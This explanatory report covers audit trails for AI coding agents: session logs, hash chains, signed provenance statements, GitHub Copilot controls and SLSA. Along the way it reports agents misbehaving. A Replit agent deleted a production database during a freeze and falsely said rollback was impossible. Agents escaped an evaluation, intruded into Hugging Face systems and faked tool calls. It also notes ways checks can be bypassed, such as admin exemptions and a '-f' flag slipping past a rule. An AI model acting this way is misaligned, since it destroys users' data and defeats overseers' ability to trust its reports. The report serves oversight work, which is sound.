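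### How a session log connects to an issue and a commit

The raw log of a session is a `.jsonl` file, a text file with one JSON record per line. At the start of each session, the developer gave the agent the project's AGENTS.md, which contains rules on testing, documentation and records of origin. As the file required, the agent asked for an issue number before continuing.

In the first case, the developer used Claude Code, and the team merged the session logs into the codebase with the generated input files. In the second, the developer used Codex, and the pull request links to the session logs and closes the issue. The second case took about 70 commits, including some that people made without the agent.

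An issue number works well as the common reference because it exists before the session starts, so it can appear in the log, the commits and the pull request. As with Agent Trace records, a log stored in a commit cannot contain that commit's hash. The committed copy also ends just before the commit, so anything the agent does afterwards will be missing unless the team saves the log again.

In the paper, Bhave and colleagues want every contribution to include commit-level metadata on the AI's involvement and a human-readable log. TMAP8's public contribution guide is less demanding. It calls for an issue number in at least one commit, in a closing line such as "(Ref. #1234)".

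The agents did not follow AGENTS.md reliably either. As sessions grew longer, they neglected explicit instructions in the file, a decline similar to the one McMillan measured. Bhave and colleagues therefore recommend a hook that automatically copies the `.jsonl` file and adds it to the commit. Their conclusion describes hook enforcement as part of the framework, but the only hook in the TMAP8 guide checks the formatting of source and input files.

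### What the AI-written summaries left out

The framework also calls for a readable version of the logs, because few reviewers will read thousands of lines of JSON. Bhave and colleagues had AI write summaries of the logs and found that these "abbreviated or obscured the agent's actual decision-making in notable ways". They do not count such cases or quote a summary, so it is unclear how often this happened or how serious it was.

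In the second validation case, the agent recommended modelling the thin oxide layer on a tungsten sample as a separate region, with an interface between the two materials. The team soon found this needlessly complicated and switched to a continuous model. A summary might accurately state that the model treats oxide and tungsten as continuous, but leave out the agent's original proposal and the team's reason for rejecting it.

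Bhave and colleagues suggest adding instructions to AGENTS.md that tell the agent to preserve critical decision points and key prompts. They give no wording and report no test of the idea, though they have collected planned improvements to the file in a GitHub issue. Such an instruction might read:

```
In the session summary, list every approach you proposed or tried
and then dropped. For each, give the reason, the prompt that settled
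the matter and the number of the log entry where it appears.
```

The entry numbers would let a reader check the summary against the raw log. The agent could still leave out a decision, though, and in a long session it could neglect this instruction as easily as the others. Such a summary is best used as an index to the raw log.

### Errors that never reach a commit

*Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) shows in more detail what raw logs add. It examines Extractor, a program that recovers message formats from compiled Apple software. Claude wrote all the code, tests and commits. The project has about 21,000 lines of code, a test suite of similar size and 210 commits. The user gave 678 instructions over 25 sessions.

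If an agent fixes a test failure before it commits, Git contains no record of the failure. Leith wrote a program that searches the transcripts for a failed test run followed by at least one edit and then a successful run of overlapping tests. In some of these sequences, the agent had broken the code on purpose to confirm that a test would fail, so a model classified the sequences based on the surrounding conversation. A person then checked every sequence the model had classed as a defect and found two misclassifications.

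Of 105 code-generation events, 15 (14.3%) contained an error that the agent corrected before committing. In eight of these the test was wrong, and in four (3.8% of all events) the program was wrong. In the other three, the agent had changed the code correctly but had not updated the tests that depended on it.

This rate includes only errors that the agent's own tests caught, so it is not the program's full error rate. Leith also counts later confirmation runs as clean events, which may understate the error rate for newly written code.

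The transcripts also help explain why a commit exists. Leith had two models classify what prompted each commit, using the conversation behind it. Fifty-six commits were for documentation and other housekeeping. Of the other 154, one model attributed 16 to a failed test, a rejected output or some other anomaly, and the other model attributed 21. They traced most of the rest to deliberate reviews, analysis and design decisions. A commit message may give the reason for a change, but the transcript also contains the user's request and the work that led to the change.

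Raw logs need some cleaning before anyone uses them as evidence. When Claude Code condenses a long session, it writes earlier events to the file again, so Leith had to remove duplicates. More than a quarter of the messages logged as coming from the user (274) were automatic notifications about background tasks. An auditor looking for human approval in a transcript therefore has to check that a person wrote the message.

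### How often the agent's statements were wrong

Leith also checked what the agent told the user. A model split the 678 replies into statements, and Leith kept the 6,818 that appeared in prominent places, such as closing paragraphs and summary tables. Two models from competing vendors judged about 3,900 of these against the code, test results and project history. Their results were similar, and the table shows Claude's.

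| Kind of statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| A single fact, such as a number of passed tests | 94.3% |
| An explanation of how existing code works | 91.1% |
| A diagnosis of what caused a problem | 89.3% |
| A proposed or completed fix | 79.4% |

The last figure is misleading because it counts every proposal the user declined as inaccurate. Without those proposals, it rises to 93.4%. Between 21.6% and 23.0% of replies contained at least one inaccurate statement, not counting proposed fixes. A person checked 400 of the models' verdicts and agreed with 93.3% to 98.2% of them, depending on the kind of statement. The rates come from one project and one vendor's agent, so they may not hold elsewhere.

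Some of the false statements contradict evidence in the same transcript. The agent wrote that certain functions ran "millions of times", although 33 seconds earlier it had counted fewer than 300,000 calls to each. On another occasion, when the user could not find a file, the agent said it was in the agent's sandbox, which the user's command line could not reach. The agent then ran the same command from the sandbox and got the same error. The file had never existed, because every earlier attempt to create it had failed without a warning. A summary that repeated either claim would have left out the evidence that it was false.

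In July 2025, an agent gave a false account of damage to a live database. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted the application's production database during a code freeze, when Lemkin had told it to change nothing. According to his posts on X, the agent then told him that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company was introducing automatic separation of development and production databases.

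A complete transcript of that session would contain the deletion command and the agent's claim about the rollback, but not necessarily evidence that the claim was false. Lemkin learned it was false only by attempting the rollback. To investigate such an incident, a team also needs the platform's records of database operations and backups.

### The US Defense Department's guidance on prompts

*Integrated Development Environment (IDE) Security*, an undated guidance page from the US Department of Defense, warns that exchanges with AI tools inside a code editor usually leave no record. It recommends that editor plug-ins log each prompt and completion with the file name, commit hash, time and user's identity (for example, from the smart card staff use to log in), and send these logs to a secure place for central auditing. Teams can also put software between the editor and the model to capture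 the traffic and add labels such as the project and its classification level. If all traffic has to pass through a server the team controls, a developer cannot avoid the log by switching off a plug-in.

When the prompt is sent, the commit that will contain the answer does not exist yet, so the commit hash can only identify the code the model started from. To link the later commit to the prompt, the guidance uses ticket numbers in branch names and a prompt identifier in the commit message, such as "Generated with Prompt ID 78a2-LLM".

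The page names Copilot, Tabnine and CodeWhisperer, and covers the developer's prompts and the model's responses. A team that uses agents would also have to log commands, their output and file edits. DoD also advises teams to treat prompts like test cases, "curated, reviewed, and versioned". This makes sense for prompt templates that people reuse, but a session log that serves as evidence should also include the clumsy prompts and failed attempts.

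For logging, the DoD guidance lists three entries from SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls: AU-2 (which events to log), AU-12 (how to generate the records) and AU-6 (how to review them). It does not list AU-11, which covers how long to keep the records.

### What to keep and for how long

Claude Code deletes session transcripts after 30 days by default, and Leith lost some before anyone noticed. The count of corrected errors therefore covers only events with a complete surviving transcript. Many teams take longer than 30 days to release a change, let alone discover a fault in it. A team that wants to keep transcripts as evidence has to copy them elsewhere by the time it merges the change.

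A useful copy of a session log contains the prompts, the replies, every command with its output, the issue number and the names of the tool and model. Bhave and colleagues see little value in putting AI models under version control, because the same version can produce different output from the same input, but they think the version number could help a later investigation. They describe the development history as "stochastically reconstructable" from the repository, meaning that current AI tools could work out roughly how it went. This would not recover the original session, so a team that deletes a log cannot expect to regenerate it from the prompts.

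Raw logs accumulate quickly, so Bhave and colleagues propose keeping full logs of recent work and "simplified or compressed versions" of older ones. Ordinary file compression loses no information, but a simplified log has the same weaknesses that the team found in its AI-written summaries.

Storing the logs in Git makes it hard to enforce any time limit on keeping them. Git keeps every committed version, so a log deleted from the current files remains in the history and in every full copy of the repository. To remove it completely, the team would have to rewrite history, which changes the hashes that the audit chain relies on. A separate store avoids this problem, but the link in the commit works only as long as the store keeps the file.

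Neither Bhave and colleagues nor DoD suggests how many years to keep logs. A sensible minimum is to keep the log of a merged change for as long as anyone uses a release containing that change, because a fault may appear late. For a validation case in a simulation program, that could be the life of the program. The team could delete the logs of abandoned work sooner, once somebody has written down why the approach failed.

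### Secrets, personal data and access

A session log can easily contain material that nobody meant to save. If the agent prints a configuration file to look up a setting, any password in the file becomes part of the transcript. A hook that commits transcripts automatically would publish the password in an open-source repository such as TMAP8's.

Another hook can catch some of these leaks. The software project Spectre, for example, uses one that scans the files in a commit for private keys and blocks the commit if it finds any. Such a hook must run after the log is added to the commit so that it scans the log too. It looks only for the typical pattern of a private key, so it would miss an ordinary password or a customer's name.

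In the refund example, the agent might query the shop's database while looking for a bug and copy customers' names and payments into the log. EU data-protection law allows the shop to keep such data only as long as it needs them for a specific purpose, which may be much shorter than an auditor would want the log kept. The simplest precaution is to give the agent invented customer records.

If secrets or personal data get into a log anyway, the team can replace the passage with a marker that records who removed it, when and why. Without the marker, a later reader couldn't tell the deletion from tampering. The team should also cancel any exposed password at once, since someone may already have copied it.

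Transcripts also show how developers work, including their mistakes and naive questions. Anyone can check the logs in TMAP8's open repository, while a central store like the one DoD recommends can restrict them to authorised staff. Git AI has a stricter rule that reserves raw transcripts for the session's creator. This would be awkward under NQA-1, because an independent reviewer could see the transcript only if the developer whose work she is checking chose to share it. A company could instead let reviewers read the transcripts of the changes they review, and require a stated reason for any wider search.

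## Signed and hash-chained records of agent sessions

Coding agents often keep their transcripts as ordinary files on the developer's machine. An agent that runs commands with the developer's permissions can edit or delete those files, and may do so by accident, for example when asked to clear out old files. If the agent writes the log itself, it can also leave out a failed command, as the agents in the TMAP8 project left decisions out of their summaries.

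*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) cites an independent investigation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a security evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators found "tool-call spoofing", or faked tool calls, in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Those agents were working on hacking tasks, so the figure is weak evidence of how often agents fake tool calls in ordinary programming. Still, because agents can fake tool calls, an auditor can't take a transcript at face value.

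### How a hash chain works

A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. The hash of each entry also covers the hash of the entry before it:

h_i = H(h_{i-1} || e_i)

Here e_i is the text of entry i, h_i is its hash, H is the hash function, and || joins the two parts end to end. The chain starts from an agreed value, h_0. Git links commits in the same way.

Real hashes are too long to calculate by hand, so this example uses a simplified one. An agent runs three clean-up commands on the shop's test database, and the log records how many rows each one deleted, written as two digits: 12, 07 and 85. The starting value h_0 is 00, and H gives the remainder when its input is divided by 97.

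- h_1 = H(0012) = 12
- h_2 = H(1207) = 43, because 1207 = 12 × 97 + 43
- h_3 = H(4385) = 20, because 4385 = 45 × 97 + 20

Suppose someone changes entry 2 from 07 to 00 to hide the seven deleted rows. A verifier calculates H(1200) and gets 36, which doesn't match the stored 43. Replacing the 43 with 36 only moves the mismatch to entry 3, because H(3685) is 96 and the log has 20.

Removing entries from the end of the log is much easier. If someone deletes entry 3 and its hash, the two remaining hashes are still correct, and a reader can't tell from the log that a third command deleted 85 rows. Someone who can rewrite the whole log can also change entry 2 and recalculate every later hash, which requires no secret because H is public.

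| Log | Stored hashes | Check using the log alone | Check with h_3 = 20 kept elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12, 43, 20 | Valid | Valid |
| Entry 2 changed | 12, 43, 20 | Mismatch at entry 2 | Mismatch at entry 2 |
| Entry 3 cut off | 12, 43 | Valid | Final hash missing |
| Entry 2 changed, chain recalculated | 12, 36, 96 | Valid | Wrong final hash |

The copy of h_3 in the last column is an outside anchor, a hash kept by someone the log writer doesn't control. An anchor protects only the entries before it, so a verifier who holds h_2 but not h_3 would miss the loss of entry 3. The logging software therefore has to send out new hashes regularly during a session.

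The toy function is also easy to defeat, because entries 00 and 97 leave the same remainder and an attacker could swap one for the other without changing any hash. SHA-256, a common choice for real logs, has 2^256 possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

If the chain formula uses H(e_i) in place of e_i, the team can delete the text of an entry that contains personal data, such as a customer's name, and still verify the rest of the log by keeping the entry's hash. If the entry is short, someone could guess the name and check the guess against the hash. To prevent this, the software can hash a random number together with the entry, and the team can delete that number along with the text.

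### Signatures, keys and outside timestamps

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. If the logging service signs the final hash, 20, the signature covers all three entries. An attacker can still recalculate the chain so that it ends in 96, but can't produce a valid signature for that hash without the private key.

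This protection fails if the agent can use the key. A separate service should hold the key and record the events itself, rather than sign whatever the agent sends it. For example, the service could run as a proxy between the agent and the database and record each deletion command before returning the result to the agent.

A timestamp from an outside service limits backdating. The service signs the log's hash together with the current time, which proves that the log existed by then. The students in Pinto and colleagues' course who asked their agent for backdated specifications could not have obtained a timestamp from the first day of the project. But a timestamp shows only the latest date the log could have been created, not when the events in it happened, so an agent could still invent a session and have the log timestamped right away.

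Teams can also publish signatures in a transparency log, an append-only list that outsiders can check. Sigstore, a signing service that Kainan and Hershman mention, does this and ties short-lived keys to people's existing identities. A thief has little time to use such a key. A signer can't quietly withdraw a signature once others have seen it, but can still sign a false session log.

### JFrog's Agentic Process Evidence

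Agentic Process Evidence, an October 2026 specification by Kainan and Hershman, defines a signed statement that links a commit to the agent sessions behind it. Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, whose products store and distribute software packages. They argue that existing records don't identify the session that introduced a change. A software bill of materials only lists a program's components, and a build record only shows how the program was built.

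The system is meant to work as follows:

1. Software attached to the harness, the program that runs the model and gives it tools, records each session. It can use hooks, read the harness's own transcript, or run as a proxy.
2. It uploads the logs to a registry, which stores them outside the agent's reach.
3. After the commit, it writes a statement containing the commit's hash and the SHA-256 hash of each log.
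4. It signs the statement with a key that the agent's tools can't access.
5. Before a merge, release or deployment, a gate fetches the statement and decides whether the change may proceed.

A session log must include an identifier, the name and version of the harness, and at least one timestamped event. The model's name is optional, but a log that includes it can record the model requested separately from the model that ran, which would help with the false vendor names that Yang and colleagues found.

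For the refund change, the main fields of the statement might be:

```
subject:       commit c41d9e...
processType:   code-development
sessionsLogs:  7f3c.json, sha256 8be2...
requirements:  PAY-318
owner:         dev@shop.example
reviewers:     dev@shop.example
result:        COMPLETED
```

The statement can also list the tools and policy documents the agent received. It uses the format of in-toto, an established framework for signed statements about steps in software production, so existing programs can check the signature.

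The specification calls for one hash per log file, not one per entry. This reveals any edit made after signing, but not edits made before the upload. A hash chain with regular outside anchors would shorten that unprotected period.

The gate first confirms that an authorised signer signed the statement and that the statement is of the required type. It then compares the commit in the statement with the commit it obtained independently, and recalculates the hash of every cited log. If everything matches, the gate applies the team's policies, such as a list of permitted models or a rule that a person must review the change.

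The gate can also use a language model to judge what a simple comparison can't settle, such as whether the agent worked on the ticket it was given. The judging software signs a separate statement of its verdict. Kainan and Hershman acknowledge that the accuracy of such judgements varies with the method and context.

If the statement is missing, the gate has to block the change. GitHub accepts a skipped or neutral result as passing a required check, so a check that skips commits without a statement would let through the changes it was supposed to stop.

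The paper describes the components but reports no evaluation or use of them, and Kainan and Hershman state that their sample records do not come from a real deployment. A signed record can still be wrong, as one sample shows. An agent writes a new file and reports that it has added a limit on incoming requests, but the hash logged for that file is the SHA-256 hash of empty input, which would mean the file is empty. The hash is surely a placeholder, but a record with the same contradiction would pass the signature and log checks. Someone would have to compare the logged hash with the file in the commit to notice.

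**Missing sessions.** Kainan and Hershman write that a valid signature does not show that the record includes every relevant fact or that its claims are true. If a developer opens a second agent in a terminal without the recording software, and both agents' edits end up in one commit, the statement lists only one session, but its signature is still valid and the log still matches its hash. The gate can detect a missing statement, but not a session missing from the statement. Combining the gate with line-level attribution, which Kainan and Hershman suggest for future work, could reveal lines that no recorded session accounts for.

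**Deleted and redacted logs.** A signature can't stop anyone from deleting a log. Kainan and Hershman see it as a benefit that the separate signed statement keeps its own information when privacy law requires a team to delete or change the log. However, a redacted log no longer matches the signed hash, so the gate they describe would block the commit unless the team had a new signed statement for the redacted copy.

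The specification recommends recording the commit that reaches the main branch, since developers often rewrite their local commits. This avoids the lost links in the refund example. But a squash merge creates that commit only during the merge, and a gate that runs before the merge needs the statement earlier. The sample statements cover commits still awaiting review. A team that squashes its pull requests would probably need one statement for the review and another for the merged commit.

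The registry needs protection from the agent too. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents exchanged unauthorised messages through an internal installation of Artifactory, JFrog's package store. The specification's sample logs are also stored in Artifactory. An agent that is allowed to download packages from such a store should not have permission to overwrite its own logs there.

### The IETF draft and TRACE

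*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a common format for session logs to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The record contains messages, tool calls, results, reasoning and system events, and a signature can cover all of it. The record can also include the Git revision and a list of agent-written line ranges, with the same four contributor types as Agent Trace.

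Different agents record different things, so a common format needs converters. The February 2026 working copy of *Verifiable Agent Conversations* (Birkholz and Heldt, 2026) drew on 1,452 sessions from five coding agents. Cursor's logs had no timestamps, session identifiers or model names, so the converter generated an identifier and entered the model as "unknown". A signature on the converted record protects the generated identifier just as it protects the genuine entries, so a team should keep the original log as well. The working copy allows this by letting a team sign a log in the agent's own format. At that stage, no converter produced the line ranges, and nobody had tested that part of the format on real data.

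The proposal's first goal is to ensure that the recorded conversation is the one that took place. Slides for an IETF meeting promised "cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior". A signature can't prove this, because it only shows that the record has not changed since someone signed it. The proposal itself notes that an agent's visible reasoning may differ from the reasoning that produced its actions. A signed copy of the visible text would not reveal the difference.

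In the first version, Birkholz and colleagues recommend signed records, write-once storage, and a retention period of at least 12 months. Write-once storage prevents changes and deletions, which a signature can at best reveal, but it also makes personal data harder to remove.

The proposal is still at an early stage. The first version appeared in February 2026 and expired on 29 August, and a second followed two days later. Its file name begins with "draft-birkholz" rather than "draft-ietf", the prefix for drafts that an IETF working group has adopted. Some other authors are building on it. IETF's *References to draft-birkholz-verifiable-agent-conversations* lists a draft on carrying agent sessions in vCon, a format for recorded conversations, and another on auditing how agents delegate work.

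TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) uses hardware attestation to reduce how much outsiders have to trust a company that controls the computer, the logging software and the key. It is unrelated to Agent Trace. Typically, a processor that supports attestation runs the agent's software in protected memory, calculates a hash of the software it loaded, and signs the result with a key tied to the chip. A verifier can then compare the hash with that of the approved software. AMD's version of attestation also encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the cloud provider's administrators can't read it.

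According to Kainan and Hershman, a TRACE record combines this measurement with the model's identity, the policy, the type of data and a hash of the tool transcript. The record does not identify the resulting commit, so a team would need to link it to the code separately. Someone also has to store the transcript, because the record contains only its hash.

OPAQUE, a company that sells protected computing environments, developed TRACE with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation announced that it would provide vendor-neutral governance for it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026) reports nearly 135,000 downloads of the reference library in ten weeks. Automated builds can download the same package many times, so the count doesn't measure how many organisations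 use it. The article also quotes OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, as saying of agents that TRACE could "prove what they actually did". Attestation can show that the approved recorder was running, but not that every action passed through it or that it had no bugs.

| Format | What the signature covers | Link to a commit | Status and backers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Process Evidence | A statement with hashes of the session logs | Yes, for coding work | Version 0.1; JFrog |
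| IETF proposal | The session log | Optional | Second draft, August 2026; three authors |
| TRACE | Software environment, model, policy and a hash of the tool transcript | No | Draft 0.2; OPAQUE and the Linux Foundation, with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute |

### Checking a log against written rules

Once a team has an intact log, it still has to find out whether the agent followed the rules. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, proposes writing those rules so that a program can do much of this work. Each rule states its source, its class, the condition to test, when to test it, and how the system should respond. A team's ban on force pushes could look like this:

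```
source:     team policy
class:      hard (no exceptions)
condition:  the command force-pushes a shared branch
test:       before the command runs
response:   block
```

For every action, the log records which rules the system tested, the results, its response and the authority behind the action. Besanson's checker then makes four passes through the log to check that the system tested every applicable rule, that it did so at a suitable point, that its response matched the rule, and that each action has a valid chain of authority. For example, the log would fail the second check if the system tested a ban only after pushing the code.

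The checker needs only the rules and the log, not the model or its prompts, so an auditor can still run it after the vendor has withdrawn the model. The work grows with the number of actions times the number of rules. A session with 2,000 actions and 30 rules needs about 60,000 comparisons in each pass over the rules, which a computer can do quickly if the conditions are simple.

Besanson tested the system on simulated purchasing, not programming. Each of the 50 runs had 1,000 orders, and orders above €50,000 needed approval. Without prevention, an average of 26.8 orders per run broke this rule. SARC prevented every violation, but so did two simpler systems. The checker found no discrepancies in the 50 SARC logs. This is weak evidence that it catches faults, since the logs came from software built to follow the specification. A harder test would remove or falsify entries and count how many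 of those changes the checker detected.

Besanson also simulated imperfect enforcement. When the system missed 10% of violations and enforcement failed 5% of the time, an average of 3.66 forbidden orders per run went through. The number that get through should depend on both the error rates and how often the opportunity arises, though Besanson concludes that it depends only on errors in enforcement. The two error rates together let through 14.5% of violations, which for 26.8 violations is about 3.9, close to his result. Twice as many large orders would produce about twice as many violations.

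A log can also pass the check when the system has missed a violation. Suppose the ban on force pushes looks for the text `git push --force`, and the agent uses the short form, `git push -f`. The system tests the rule, finds no match and records that result. The checker confirms that the test took place at the right time but does not repeat it, so it reports no problem. Besanson acknowledges that a system with a wrong condition is auditable against the wrong rule.

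A rule may also be missing. If the refund team has no rule about audit logging, the checker has nothing to compare the deleted log call with. The signed session log may contain the deletion and every hash may match, but that doesn't show that the change was right.

### Protecting the log and getting people to read it

The companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus recommends practical steps for making agents auditable. Agent developers should record inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs and outcomes. They should also record how the agent divided up its goal and how retrieved information influenced its decisions, and build an interface where users can inspect what the agent did on their behalf. Deploying organisations should set up alerts based on the audit data.

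The Consensus takes several of its examples from companies. Google warns that logs need their own security because the user inputs and sensitive tool parameters they contain make them targets. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework links each action to a cryptographic chain of evidence, from the plan to the tool call. The Consensus describes the resulting logs as "tamper-proof", although a chain only makes tampering detectable. It presents these practices as guidance and does not compare how well they work.

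The refund team could follow this advice without adopting the new formats. A proxy could write each tool call to a store that the agent's account can't access. Every few minutes, it could send the latest hash to a second account with a different administrator. At the commit, it could sign the final hash and attach the ticket number. An alert could warn the team if the hashes stop arriving while the agent is still working, since the simplest cause of an incomplete log is a recorder that has stopped.

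People also need to find the relevant part of a long log. Aryan and Ekaputra's *Semantic Provenance and Policy-Aware Explanations for Agentic Coding Systems* describes a system that stores an agent's actions as linked data, including blocked commands and the policy that blocked them. A developer can ask why the system refused a command, or which later actions used a file the agent had edited. In their tests on a small Python project, typical queries took 13 to 31 milliseconds. They have not yet tested whether the answers help developers understand a session better than an ordinary text log does.

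A signed record can include a claim that someone reviewed the change. In JFrog's sample for a developer working with an agent, the same person is listed as owner and reviewer, which would not count as independent verification under the nuclear quality standard. Even if the reviewer field names a second person, the signature shows only that the recording software entered that name. If the reviewer signs with her own key, the record shows that someone with access to that key approved the change, but that person may have approved it without reading it.

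Records of access to the log will show if a reviewer approved a change without opening the transcript, though they can't prove that she read what she opened. Birkholz and colleagues call for such records where authorities inspect logs, and a company could also keep them for its own reviewers.

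## GitHub and SLSA: protecting repository history and agent identity

A hosting platform can check who approved a change more reliably than recording software on a developer's machine, because people have to log in before they push, approve or merge. GitHub, the largest such platform, also runs its own coding agent, Copilot cloud agent (called Copilot coding agent until spring 2026). A developer assigns it a task, and it works on GitHub's servers and opens a pull request. GitHub therefore controls the agent, its account, the repository and most of the records.

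### Who appears as the author

Copilot is the author of every commit the agent makes, and the developer who gave it the task is the co-author. In March 2026, GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) introduced a trailer named `Agent-Logs-Url`, which links each commit to the session log. If the shop's developer handed PAY-318 to Copilot, the message could look like this, with descriptions in place of the addresses:

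```
Require a second approver for refunds over 500 euros

Ticket: PAY-318
Co-authored-by: (the developer)
Agent-Logs-Url: (address of the session log)
```

GitHub supplies the last two lines. The ticket number is there only if the agent has followed the team's own rule.

"Co-author" here means the person who made the request, even if that person wrote none of the code. Agents on a developer's machine usually list the developer as the author and themselves as the co-author. Anyone counting agent commits therefore has to search both the author and co-author fields, as *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) did for Claude, Cursor and Copilot. The search also had to ignore capitalization, because some agents write "Co-Authored-By" where GitHub recommends "Co-authored-by".

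Until April 2026 Copilot did not sign its commits, which made it easy to impersonate. In June 2025 a developer who blogs as safnet (2025) copied the agent's author details from an earlier commit and made a commit that appeared to come from Copilot. Only the missing "Verified" badge showed that it was fake. The developer also had to turn off the repository's signature requirement to accept Copilot's real work. Copilot now signs its commits (GitHub, *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits*, 2026), so a repository that requires signatures can accept them and reject unsigned imitations, though a signature does not show that anyone has read the code.

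### Session logs and the audit log

| Record | Contents | Who can read it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | Author, requester, signature, link to the log | Anyone with access to the repository | As long as the Git history |
| Cloud session log | Copilot's reasoning, the tools it used, its changes | Anyone with access to the repository | Life of the account |
| Audit log | Action, session identifier, person who initiated it | Enterprise owners and authorised staff | 180 days |
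| Streamed session data | Prompts, responses, tool calls | The enterprise that receives it | As long as the enterprise keeps it |
| Local session | Full record of a session on the developer's machine | The developer, unless she shares it | Until she deletes it |

The audit log covers actions across a company's GitHub account. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* lists four key fields for agent activity: the action, a marker that the actor is an agent, the session identifier and the user who initiated the action. An auditor can filter the log for Copilot and see, for example, which developer asked it to open a pull request and in which session it did so.

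These entries are gone after 180 days, so GitHub recommends streaming the log to a separate system. If someone finds a fault in the refund code after seven months, an auditor without such a copy can still use the commit's trailer to find the session log. The audit log also omits prompts that developers send from their own machines. Some companies collect these with hooks that copy events to their own logging service.

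GitHub calls the trailer a "permanent link". *Demystifying GitHub Copilot Security Controls* (jorgebalderas, 2025), a post on a Microsoft developer blog, says the session logs last for the life of the account. GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* adds that users can archive cloud sessions but not delete them. This prevents developers from erasing the record, but it also prevents them from deleting a session in which the agent printed a customer's name or a password. A company that closes its account has to copy the logs first, or its trailers will point to logs that no longer exist.

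Local sessions are less secure as evidence. Copilot's command-line version stores the full record on the developer's machine and, according to GitHub, syncs session data with their account by default. The developer can turn off syncing or delete the session.

Enterprises that manage their employees' accounts have another option. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) announced in July that they can stream session data from the cloud agent, the command line and several code editors. Each record has a user, a time and the text of a request or response. GitHub trims texts that would exceed its 1 MB limit and marks them as truncated. The documented fields include neither a commit hash nor an agent session identifier, so unless the text contains one, an auditor has to match the record to a commit by user and time.

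### Protected branches, rulesets and the people exempt from them

GitHub restricts Copilot more tightly than it restricts a person with write access. According to GitHub's list of risks and mitigations, the agent can push to only one branch per task and cannot run `git push` or other Git commands directly. It opens its pull requests as drafts and cannot mark them as ready for review, approve them or merge them. Automated jobs such as tests wait until someone with write access has looked at the code and started them. Administrators can waive this approval step for faster feedback, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026).

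An agent that runs on a developer's machine has none of these limits. It can do whatever the developer's account can do, so the team has to protect the branch itself. With GitHub's branch protection rules or its newer rulesets, the server rejects force pushes to the main branch and blocks a pull request from merging until the required number of people have approved it and the required checks have passed.

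By default, repository administrators can merge without the approvals that a branch protection rule requires, although a team can remove this exemption. A ruleset instead exempts the roles, teams and apps on its bypass list. Anyone who can edit a rule can also turn it off, force-push and turn it back on. An agent that uses an administrator's credentials may be able to do all of this.

Outsiders can't easily find out whether a project has such exemptions. *From Traceability to Justifiability* tried to read the branch protection settings of 30 public repositories and failed on all of them, because GitHub shows these settings only to administrators. GitHub publishes some rulesets, but it returned an empty list both for a repository without rulesets and for one whose rulesets were unreadable.

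In the refund example, the shop could require signatures, one approval and a check for the ticket number, and block force pushes to the main branch. These controls would work as follows:

| Event | What GitHub does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Someone makes an unsigned commit under Copilot's name | Rejects it | Someone with bypass rights lets it through |
| The developer approves the change she asked Copilot for | Does not count her approval | A colleague approves it unread |
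| Someone force-pushes the main branch after the merge | Rejects the push | An administrator switches the rule off first |
| The commit has no ticket number | Blocks the merge, because the team's check fails | The number belongs to another ticket |
| A squash merge drops the trailers | Allows it | The commit no longer links to the session log |
| The agent deletes the line that logs refunds | Allows it | The shop stops recording who refunded what |

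In the last case, the required approval is the only one of these controls that could catch the mistake, and only if the colleague is paying attention.

A team that requires signatures but no approvals would lose even that chance. Tenki, a vendor of development tools, warns that in this setup agent commits carry a "Verified" badge and can reach the main branch without review. A person still has to merge Copilot's pull request but doesn't have to read it first.

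### SLSA's rules for the history of a branch

If an administrator switches off a rule for ten minutes, the Git history looks as if the rule had always applied. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a security framework for software production, has a requirement that addresses this problem. Its early versions focused on how programs are built. In November, SLSA (2025) released version 1.2, which added a "source track" for writing, reviewing and storing code.

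| Level | Requirement | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A version control system | The code is in Git |
| 2 | An unbroken branch history, with a record of how each revision came about | Nobody can force-push the main branch, and the platform records who changed it and when |
| 3 | Enforcement of the organisation's own rules on chosen branches | The platform checks every change for a ticket number |
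| 4 | Agreement of two trusted persons to every change | A second person has to agree before the merge |

Under SLSA's *Source*, the current specification of the track, a branch's history is unbroken if the branch moves from revision *a* to revision *b* only when *a* is an ancestor of *b*. A force push that drops commits violates this condition. A squash merge satisfies it because the platform builds the new commit on top of the current main branch. A repository can therefore reach Level 2 and still lose the agent's individual commits and trailers at every squash merge. Under SLSA, the platform may also be unable to provide assurances about anything on an unprotected branch, which is where an agent works.

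Continuity applies to the rules as well as the commits. An organisation can claim a rule only from the first revision that the platform accepted with the rule in force. If somebody switches the rule off and a commit gets in, the claim has to start again from a later revision. The ten-minute exemption is still possible, but the organisation can't then claim that the rule applied throughout.

The one permitted exception is that an organisation may remove content from its history to meet legal or privacy requirements, for instance after someone commits a session log containing customers' names. The organisation must have a documented process for this and should log the removal. SLSA also recommends requiring an administrator to get the agreement of at least one other trusted person. People who depend on the old revisions may be unable to find them afterwards.

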